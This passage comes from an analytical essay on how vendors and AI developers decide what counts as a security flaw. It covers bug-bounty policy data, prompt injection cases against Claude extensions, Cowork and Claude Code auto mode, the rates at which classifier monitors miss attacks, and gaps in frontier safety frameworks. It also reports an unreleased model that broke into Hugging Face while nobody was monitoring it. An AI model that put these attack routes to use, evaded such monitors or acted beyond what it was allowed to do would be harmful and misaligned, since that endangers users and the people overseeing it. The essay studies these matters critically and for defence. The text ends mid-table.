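Microsoft's practice also shows that a user's mistake doesn't rule out a vulnerability. In February 2026 it fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and in all three Windows failed to warn users properly about running downloaded code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that one of them let an attacker's content run without any warning once the user clicked a malicious link. The most likely difference from the ZIP case is that Microsoft had intended Windows to show a warning here. If so, Microsoft treats a missing warning as a vulnerability when it meant to provide one and as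 "by design" when it did not, even though the user is equally uninformed in both cases.

### A test for deception

A fairer test would be whether the product gave the person accurate information when they made the choice. People are held responsible for a decision because they could have known better. The vendor has little to fix if the screen showed accurate information and the person believed the attacker instead. But if the screen misled them, the attacker was using the product to deceive them, and usually only the vendor can correct that.

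The test should cover only information the product has. Windows cannot verify that a caller really works for technical support, but it can read which command a shortcut will run. The test is also harder to apply when a product shows no warning, as in the ZIP case. A vendor can reasonably answer that people stop reading warnings if they see too many, as Microsoft argued about UAC prompts in 2009.

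The test gives a mixed result for the shortcuts. The warning about downloaded files was vague but true, so Microsoft's position is fairly strong in the case of someone who saw it and opened the file without checking further. But the Properties window misled anyone who opened it to decide whether the file was safe, and in those cases Windows was at fault. How urgently Microsoft should have fixed this depends on how many people were misled.

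Suppose a fraudster poses as a regular supplier and emails an accountant new bank details, saying the account belongs to the supplier's new bookkeeper, J. Marsh. The accountant enters the details in a banking app, which looks up the account and shows Marsh's name, so the accountant confirms the payment. The app showed the correct name, and the loss does not reveal a fault in it. The bank might still be wise to delay large payments to new accounts.

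Suppose instead that the app copies the payee's name from the fraudster's invoice, although the bank's records show that the account belongs to Marsh. The accountant checks the name on the screen, sees the supplier's, and confirms. The email, the loss and the click are the same, but this app has a fault that the bank should repair. A vendor that dismissed every attack involving a user's mistake would never check where the name on the screen came from.

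## AI products since 2023: reports rejected as outside the threat model

The Windows shortcut flaw let attackers mislead a person. With an AI assistant, attackers can also manipulate the model. In a prompt injection, an outsider does this through hidden instructions, while in a jailbreak, the user manipulates the model into producing something its developer forbids. AI companies have had to decide whether either counts as a fault in their products, and most have published no answer.

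### What 264 companies put in writing

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the rules under which 264 AI companies accept reports of security faults. They chose the companies from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, to exclude firms that merely use "AI" in their advertising. They looked for each company's policy in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on bounty platforms and through web searches, and then checked the company's own site. They found 168 documents, and no policy or contact address for the other 96 companies (36%).

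Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI faults. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them first coded the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty programme.

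The table shows how often the policies placed some common faults in or out of scope, by Piao and colleagues' count.

| Type of fault | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Tampering with training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
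| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, so the study's percentages need some care. Its 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection, for example, comes from 10 of 14 mentions. The pattern is still clear enough: companies readily accept faults that they can describe by what an attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and 91% of the mentions of such faults put them in scope. They are much less willing to accept an unwanted output or a jailbreak. In 2019, Valve also moved its rules toward describing what an attacker gains, after an exclusion worded as a technique had kept out a serious flaw. A researcher who labels a report "jailbreak" will probably do worse than one who shows that the same trick lets a stranger read a customer's files.

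Among the companies that explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five said that the results were hard to reproduce, four that the risk was low, and two that they could not patch the problem. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason holds for Google's other customers, because someone who jailbreaks their own chat hasn't broken into anything. But it doesn't account for what that person then does with the answer. The second resembles Microsoft's claim in 2000 that its immutable laws followed from how computers work, and it could become outdated in the same way.

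### Silence is the commonest policy

Piao and colleagues classified 46 of the companies as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The researchers could find no reporting channel for 96 of the restrictive companies, and only the other seven expressly refused AI reports. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

In the proactive group, nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 mostly add AI products or faults to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI, send AI reports to a separate channel and pay nothing for them.

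A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. The makers of Cursor, a coding assistant, have such a policy, yet they fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Of the companies with such policies, 49 use bounty platforms whose forms include AI categories, so a researcher can file a report there without knowing whether it is in scope.

The study then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the sampled companies, taken from a public database of AI failures, and with 260 academic papers (359 according to the methods section) from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about them. The academic papers, like the policies, dealt mostly with technical attacks. The companies were also slow to respond to research. Academics published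 the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

Both comparisons are skewed. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, which favour misinformation over thefts that nobody noticed, and security conferences favour technical work. The researchers also couldn't see private bounty programmes or the companies' internal testing. The mismatch doesn't prove that bounties should cover harmful content, because chatbots make too many false statements for a company to pay for each one. Piao and colleagues recommend only that companies monitor such harms and share enough data for outsiders to study them.

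### Four developers' rules on jailbreaks and prompt injection

By August 2025, when the study's data end, the leading developers had adopted quite different rules. OpenAI argued that "model security issues are not well suited for bug bounty programs" because nobody can fix them directly, and that solving them takes research. Google acknowledged that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" but ran a dedicated reward programme for abuse reports. Microsoft published a severity table for AI faults and revised its AI rules more often than any other company, mostly to adjust the rewards. Anthropic invited reports on the safety of its models and extended its bounty to jailbreaks, in the hope of improving its safeguards.

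Companies in the sample were more willing to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaking. This makes sense because the victim of prompt injection is usually someone other than the person typing. A few companies wrote that distinction into their rules, including one that accepted reports of AI faults only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

OpenAI's rule sets what the company will pay for, so a customer can't infer from it whether OpenAI claims that its products resist jailbreaks. Companies that do pay for reports of AI faults treat them much like other faults. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI faults, 20 paid their ordinary rates, nine paid more than they did for most comparable faults, and four paid less.

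### The Claude Desktop Extensions dispute

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can operate other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Desktop Extensions package these connections for one-click installation. Desktop Extensions run with all of the user's permissions and without a sandbox, the restricted environment that keeps browser extensions from directly accessing the rest of the computer.

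On 9 February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that hostile text in a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counts 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users. LayerX had already told Anthropic, which "decided not to fix it at this time".

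Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose what to install and which permissions to grant. The attack worked only on someone who had intentionally installed the tools and let them run without prompts, and Anthropic advised the same caution as with any third-party software. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), a spokesperson added that the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls define the security boundary, and that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection.

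BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE* notes that LayerX assigned the score of 10 itself and that the flaw had no CVE identifier. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* puts the severity at around 7.6 to 8.0. Claude's desktop app can't run code by default. The user has to switch on the calendar connection, install a separate tool that can run commands, grant permissions to both, and then ask Claude to act on the calendar. LayerX doesn't say how many of the 10,000 users had this setup, so far fewer may have been exposed.

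Geordie AI took Anthropic's position seriously, because any fix would either restrict what Claude can do or require a reliable defence against prompt injection, which nobody had. But it thought Anthropic had left users with a responsibility they lacked the tools to manage. Users had no easy way to see which combinations of extensions were dangerous.

Outside experts disagreed about who should act. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, told CSO Online that agents are meant to chain actions together and that companies should control how they deploy them, although Anthropic should improve its permission limits. Steven Eric Fisher, formerly of Walmart, spread the blame widely and pointed to the lack of a common standard. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC blamed a young software company for moving into an area it did not understand. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, noted that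 Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming tool, and then shipped Desktop Extensions without one.

Lambros's point is the most damaging, since it shows that Anthropic knew how to offer more protection. Anthropic's use of the word "local" is also questionable, because the tool runs on the user's computer but the attacker can be elsewhere. Chrome's developers exclude attackers who already have the user's rights on the machine, whereas a stranger who sends a calendar invitation starts without those rights and gains them through the attack.

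The local-attacker argument fits a later case better. In July 2026 the security company Armadin described how an attacker could break out of the isolation around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Such an attacker could do a lot of damage without Claude. A remaining concern in the report is that security software may not detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine.

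Anthropic has since announced, in a 22 October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would soon check each action automatically by default and block risky ones. The update doesn't mention Desktop Extensions, so it is unclear whether the check would stop LayerX's attack.

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported on 25 November that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software that other companies had built on MCP. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately still had no fix. The researchers did not report any breach of Anthropic's own systems.

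### A weakness that other companies share

Anthropic was right that other AI products share the underlying weakness. A month before LayerX's report, the security firm Miggo described a flaw in Google's Gemini that let attackers use calendar invitations to get at private data, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*. In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection flaws. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the products he had covered by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Grith's *They Hacked Claude, Gemini, and Copilot (And No One Told You)* describes a single attack that worked on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

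The problem persisted in newer models. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed that a hostile codebase could make both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run malicious code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The user only had to ask for a review of the code, a common way to look for security flaws. OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

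Products that share a weakness can still differ in how much damage it does. LayerX's Roy Paz told CSO Online that he had tried the agents of Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that they asked for permission before going beyond the user's instructions, while Claude's extensions could pass work to one another without asking. LayerX made the complaint, so an outside replication would be useful. If Paz is right, Anthropic can fairly say that it cannot make the model impossible to deceive, but it could still have limited what a deceived model was able to do.

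### When the attacker deceives the model

Companies have long excluded social engineering from their bounty rules, but that exclusion is harder to justify for AI. Piao and colleagues found that Amazon's policy describes AI content as "susceptible to solicitation and social engineering", and an attacker does persuade a model with words. However, the usual worries about consent and distress don't arise when the target is a model in a researcher's own account. The developer can also retrain the model or restrict its powers, which it can't do to somebody else's staff.

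When an attack targets people, it is fair to ask whether the product gave them accurate information when they made their choice. With prompt injection, the user may never get to make a choice. Someone who connected a calendar in January hasn't agreed to whatever a stranger writes in it in February, and may not see the text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's advice to be careful when installing extensions helps little here, because every extension may be genuine and working properly, and the danger comes from combining them and from text that arrives later.

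The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* quotes a rule of thumb from Udo Schneider of Trend Micro. An agent should have at most two of four abilities at once: communicating with the outside, reaching sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information for the long term. He argues that current models cannot distinguish content from instructions because everything they receive is text. He thinks users can reasonably take more risk than this if they do so consciously. Few people who install a second extension are likely to know that they are taking that extra risk.

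Anthropic's own research suggests that asking users to approve each action often doesn't restore real consent. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks during which one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake.

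Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The figures also weaken its reply to LayerX, which relied on the user having let the tools run without prompts. That step is common in Claude Code, where 62% of users had at some time turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Claude Code users are mostly programmers, and LayerX's report concerned a different product, but if even programmers tire of the prompts, other users probably do too.

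Sometimes the user has not agreed to anything. In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that Claude for Chrome could mistake another browser extension's simulated click for the user's own and then read the user's email and documents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm rated this as more serious if the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking. Consent means even less when the risky setting is the default. After Rehberger reported a way to steal private data through Claude, Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* noted that the network access involved was on by default for Pro and Max accounts.

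A developer can still reasonably hold users responsible for choices they understood. If a programmer reads a plain warning and then switches off every check on a machine full of passwords, the developer has a good case. Its case is much weaker if the user only accepted a default or installed two tools that looked harmless.

### A test with no successful attacks

The automated check in Claude Code is called auto mode. A separate program, called a classifier, reviews what Claude is about to do and blocks anything that looks destructive or contrary to the user's wishes. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026.

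To support the change, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the product with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The testers ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable automatic review, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

Willison (2026), a developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster that year, wanted to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation. On 26 August Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, using the model Opus 5 in auto mode, that ran an attacker's code on the user's machine. One version worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.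 Press reports such as Constantin's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) gave the success rate as "up to 80%".

Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger warned against reading his numbers as a general success rate. Even 15% is well above zero. Both results can be correct, because the 72 scenarios in the commissioned test did not include Rehberger's attack. The ten repetitions made the results for those scenarios more precise but provided no information about other attacks.

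Anthropic disclosed two limits of the test. The attacks had been tuned to fool an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test, but a real attacker would tune them to the current model. The testers also used their own software to connect each product to a browser, which left out the protections in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic wrote that the results therefore measured the underlying model more than a complete product.

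Even with the permission checks switched off and no auto mode, the same attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or two times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the absence of successful attacks with it on is poor evidence of how much protection it adds.

Other test results later in the same announcement give a more modest and more accurate picture than the zero. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find where the classifier fails. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic added that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

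Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", a label for reports that need no fix. According to Crosley, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, which couldn't be expected to catch determined attacks made of individually harmless steps. It considered the real boundary to be operating system isolation and limits on network access. Microsoft had taken much the same position on UAC in 2007.

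Crosley thought this answer was honest, and more responsible than promising something no classifier could deliver, but objected to marketing the zero as a property of the product. Rehberger was harsher and found the zero hard to reconcile with the rejection of his report. His complaint seems fair, because Anthropic had tested auto mode as a defence against prompt injection and publicised the result, yet less than three weeks later a successful attack on auto mode did not count as a security fault.

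In Anthropic's favour, Willison (2026) came to agree with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed hostile instructions. The attacker had arranged Claude's surroundings so that a sensible step had a harmful result. A test of prompt injection could properly exclude such an attack. But users care much less about the label than about whether a stranger can run code on their computers, and they had no reason to expect the difference to matter.

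In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A classifier for destructive commands can easily misclassify a clean-up as an attack, and tests that count only successful attacks will not show this error.

Anthropic tightened auto mode within a week of Rehberger's publication. In Claude Code 2.1.257, released on 1 September, auto mode no longer automatically approves several ways of getting around network limits or reaching cloud credentials, unless the user's environment marks them as expected. It also asks once before Claude first reads a file outside the working folders. Crosley points out that Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

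## What AI safety frameworks left out, 2023 to 2026

Anyone with a copy of Claude Code can test auto mode by attacking it. Frontier safety frameworks are harder to check because they consist mostly of promises about what a company will do once its models become dangerous enough. If a company leaves a threat out of its framework, it has not promised to test whether a new model makes that threat worse, or to delay the model if it does. Outsiders who think the threat should be included have no bug to report and no procedure like the CVE Program's for disputing the decision.

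### Four kinds of exclusion

Some exclusions concern who the attacker is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, did not require the company's protections against theft of its model weights to stop "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us".

Other exclusions concern the type of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that helped criminals steal $10 billion without injuring anyone would fall below that threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

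A company can also exclude a stage in a model's life, such as training, testing or use by the company's own staff. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards against misuse before public release, but only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

A company can exclude weaker attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that the model's new safeguards did not aim "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks". These are tricks that get some forbidden answers out of a model but do not work reliably.

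A safety claim covers a threat only if the threat falls within all of the claim's limits. Suppose a terrorist group had found a reliable jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 and used it to plan a cyberattack. The attacker, the stage and the strength of the attack would all have been in scope. But the new safeguards dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so Anthropic had not designed them to stop a cyberattack.

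### Models still in testing

The usual reason for waiting until release is that outside users can't misuse a model they can't access. This is a good argument about misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't apply to a model that does damage by itself during a test.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

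OpenAI's framework did allow for earlier checks. If the company's forecasts suggested that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it would choose a point before development ended to apply the framework. Early coverage therefore depended on a forecast, and an underestimate could leave out a model that posed a severe risk.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its new monitoring samples every token (the small units of text a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, which may help explain why a company would not monitor every test. OpenAI now requires the monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

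Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In April 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, but the company had apparently not published the rewritten framework by early December.

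OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It applies to models the company has released, and it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

### The attackers on Anthropic's list

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its ASL-3 Standard had one part on misuse and another on the theft of model weights. Both parts applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

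For theft, Anthropic put these groups in scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees, although a footnote excluded those with the most access
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard put two groups out of scope. The first was state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an employee. The second was about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

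Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This makes sense for the weapons in question, because a state that employs experienced weapons scientists gains little from a model that is dangerous mainly because it can bring an undergraduate closer to their level.

Anthropic also tied its reason for the exclusion to a test, which vendors of ordinary software rarely do. Before relying on ASL-3, it had to check that the model was well below a higher threshold, the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model above that threshold would probably need the ASL-4 Standard, which was not yet written in detail but would include protection against theft by states. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did not need that standard.

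The reason is weaker if the thief is not the final user. A state could pass stolen weights to an armed group it supports, or lose them to another thief, and nobody can recall a copied file. Terrorist organisations, which Anthropic put in scope, could get the model this way without breaking into Anthropic. This may be unlikely, since a state might well keep its copy secret to preserve its advantage, but testing how much the model helps a state doesn't measure the risk that others will get it.

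The excluded groups are by definition excellent hackers, but the 2025 policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed continuing study. A model could therefore pass the weapons test and still be very useful to these groups for hacking, their main work. This gap may not have mattered much for the models of May 2025, but it would for a model like Astra, which OpenAI believes can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

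Feasibility was probably a factor too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, cites Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that the strongest security is not currently possible. A company that can't stop an attacker has a good reason not to promise that it will, but this doesn't show that the attacker would do little harm with the model.

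Attackers excluded from a safety claim may still face protections meant for others. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. As an illustration, if the weights took up one terabyte and an attacker could send out only one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, during which Anthropic might notice. The company described its first version of the limits as preliminary, but hoped the limits would eventually make theft very difficult even for someone who had already broken into much of its network.

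### RAND's five security levels

Several frameworks describe protection against theft on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations
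- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The scale makes exclusions easier to compare. A company that aims for SL3 also tells readers that it does not expect to stop theft by a leading state. But the scale covers only theft, so a company with excellent security could still have weak protection against misuse by its own customers.

Anthropic's ASL numbers are a different scale from the SL numbers, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, SL3 includes insiders, while the ASL-3 Standard excluded some of them. Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the security standard Anthropic had planned for ASL-4.

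### Why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a method of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic concentrated on these because biosecurity experts had told it that making weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and that attempts often fail. It concluded that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping someone repeatedly over a long period, so it did not try to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

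Suppose a novice needs help at 20 steps of a project, and a jailbreak works on 80% of questions. If success on each question is independent, the jailbreak has about a 1% chance of working at all 20 steps. The novice can try other jailbreaks when one fails, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

The argument is less reassuring about people who already know most of the process. Anthropic noted that such projects often have one or more bottlenecks. A person who needs help at only two steps would succeed 64% of the time with the same jailbreak. Focusing on universal jailbreaks therefore addresses the risk from the novices described in the ASL-3 threshold better than the risk from trained scientists.

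To block universal jailbreaks, Anthropic added classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs. The company first described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Slower checks ran afterwards to find jailbreaks that had got through, and Anthropic aimed to strengthen the classifiers against new ones within days or weeks. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so they were narrower than the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold that required them.

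A bug bounty paid for universal jailbreaks that got past the classifiers. This directed outside researchers towards the attacks that worried Anthropic most, but gave them less reason to report narrower ones. Microsoft's treatment of UAC had a similar drawback, since Forshaw saw no point in reporting odd behaviour that later led to a real vulnerability.

Anthropic has since prepared for stronger attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it met its goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The goal concerned classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic hoped such work would keep it ahead of even state-sponsored teams.

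### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's original framework treated persuasion as one of the risks it tracked most closely, but the company dropped persuasion from that group in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In the review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

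OpenAI introduced five criteria for tracking a risk, partly based on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm in particular. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. It said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigate influence operations.

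How a framework defines severe harm largely determines which threats it covers. OpenAI measures severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a campaign that changed the result of an election would not count unless it also led to one of these. A developer can reasonably limit its framework to physical and economic disasters, but that choice reflects a judgment about which harms matter most and is little evidence of how persuasive its models are.

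Google DeepMind went the other way in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations, causing extra harm "at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company said the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold still excludes manipulation with smaller effects, so the two companies differ less than the headlines suggest. Both care mainly about severe harm, but Google DeepMind has described a level of manipulative ability that a model could reach.

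Anthropic also left out persuasion. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" for a commitment. Its current policy has no threshold for persuasion either. Its separate usage policy forbids customers from spreading misinformation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since brought the subject back in part, listing "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among the risks it covers. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". OpenAI therefore can't base a release decision on which tier of manipulative ability a model has reached.

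OpenAI's reason is that monitoring for influence operations after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, because an operation's success also depends on money, fake accounts and the people it reaches, which laboratory tests capture poorly. But monitoring works only while the company runs the model, so it doesn't cover what people do with stolen or published weights.

### Arguments in place of lists

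On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. Four smaller revisions followed, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. On a page last updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the current version.

Anthropic had come to think that listing the controls future models would need was "overly rigid", so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead describes what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold and which attackers the argument should cover. For example, if a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new kinds of weapons, the argument should also cover well-resourced groups, and would probably require security at about SL4.

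For models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, the safety argument should cover the widest range of threats, including users backed by "top-tier states" and malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access". Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". This is far more demanding than the ASL-3 list, which excluded targeted attacks by states and the insiders with the most access.

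However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused to build such protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's plans for acting on its own are more modest. It will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. For new kinds of weapons, it plans to extend protections of that strength to more uses, but it does not plan to adopt SL4 security. It therefore still does not promise to withstand, by itself, attacks from the states it excluded in 2025. For models that automate research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive records of its AI development, which it will search for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

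Anthropic also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match those protections or delay. Both promises require Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals, and it concedes it will often lack that information.

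Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They came to view it more favourably because Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection and the old commitment contained an escape clause for cases where competitors did less. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

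Anthropic does that reporting in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned models in eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The claim about threat modeling bears directly on exclusions, because it requires the company to defend the completeness of its list of threats. In 2025 the company could state who was out of scope with a sentence of explanation.

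An argument is also harder to check than a list. An auditor can establish whether access to model weights requires a second person's approval, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

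The policy also allows Anthropic to do more than it promises. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Exclusions at four developers

The table lists the main exclusions in recent texts from four developers. The entry for Meta relies on METR's comparison of frameworks at the end of 2025. A company may still address an excluded threat elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear risks to a list for further research because it can't study them fully without classified information, but it still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

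| Developer and text | What it leaves out or does not promise |
|---|---|
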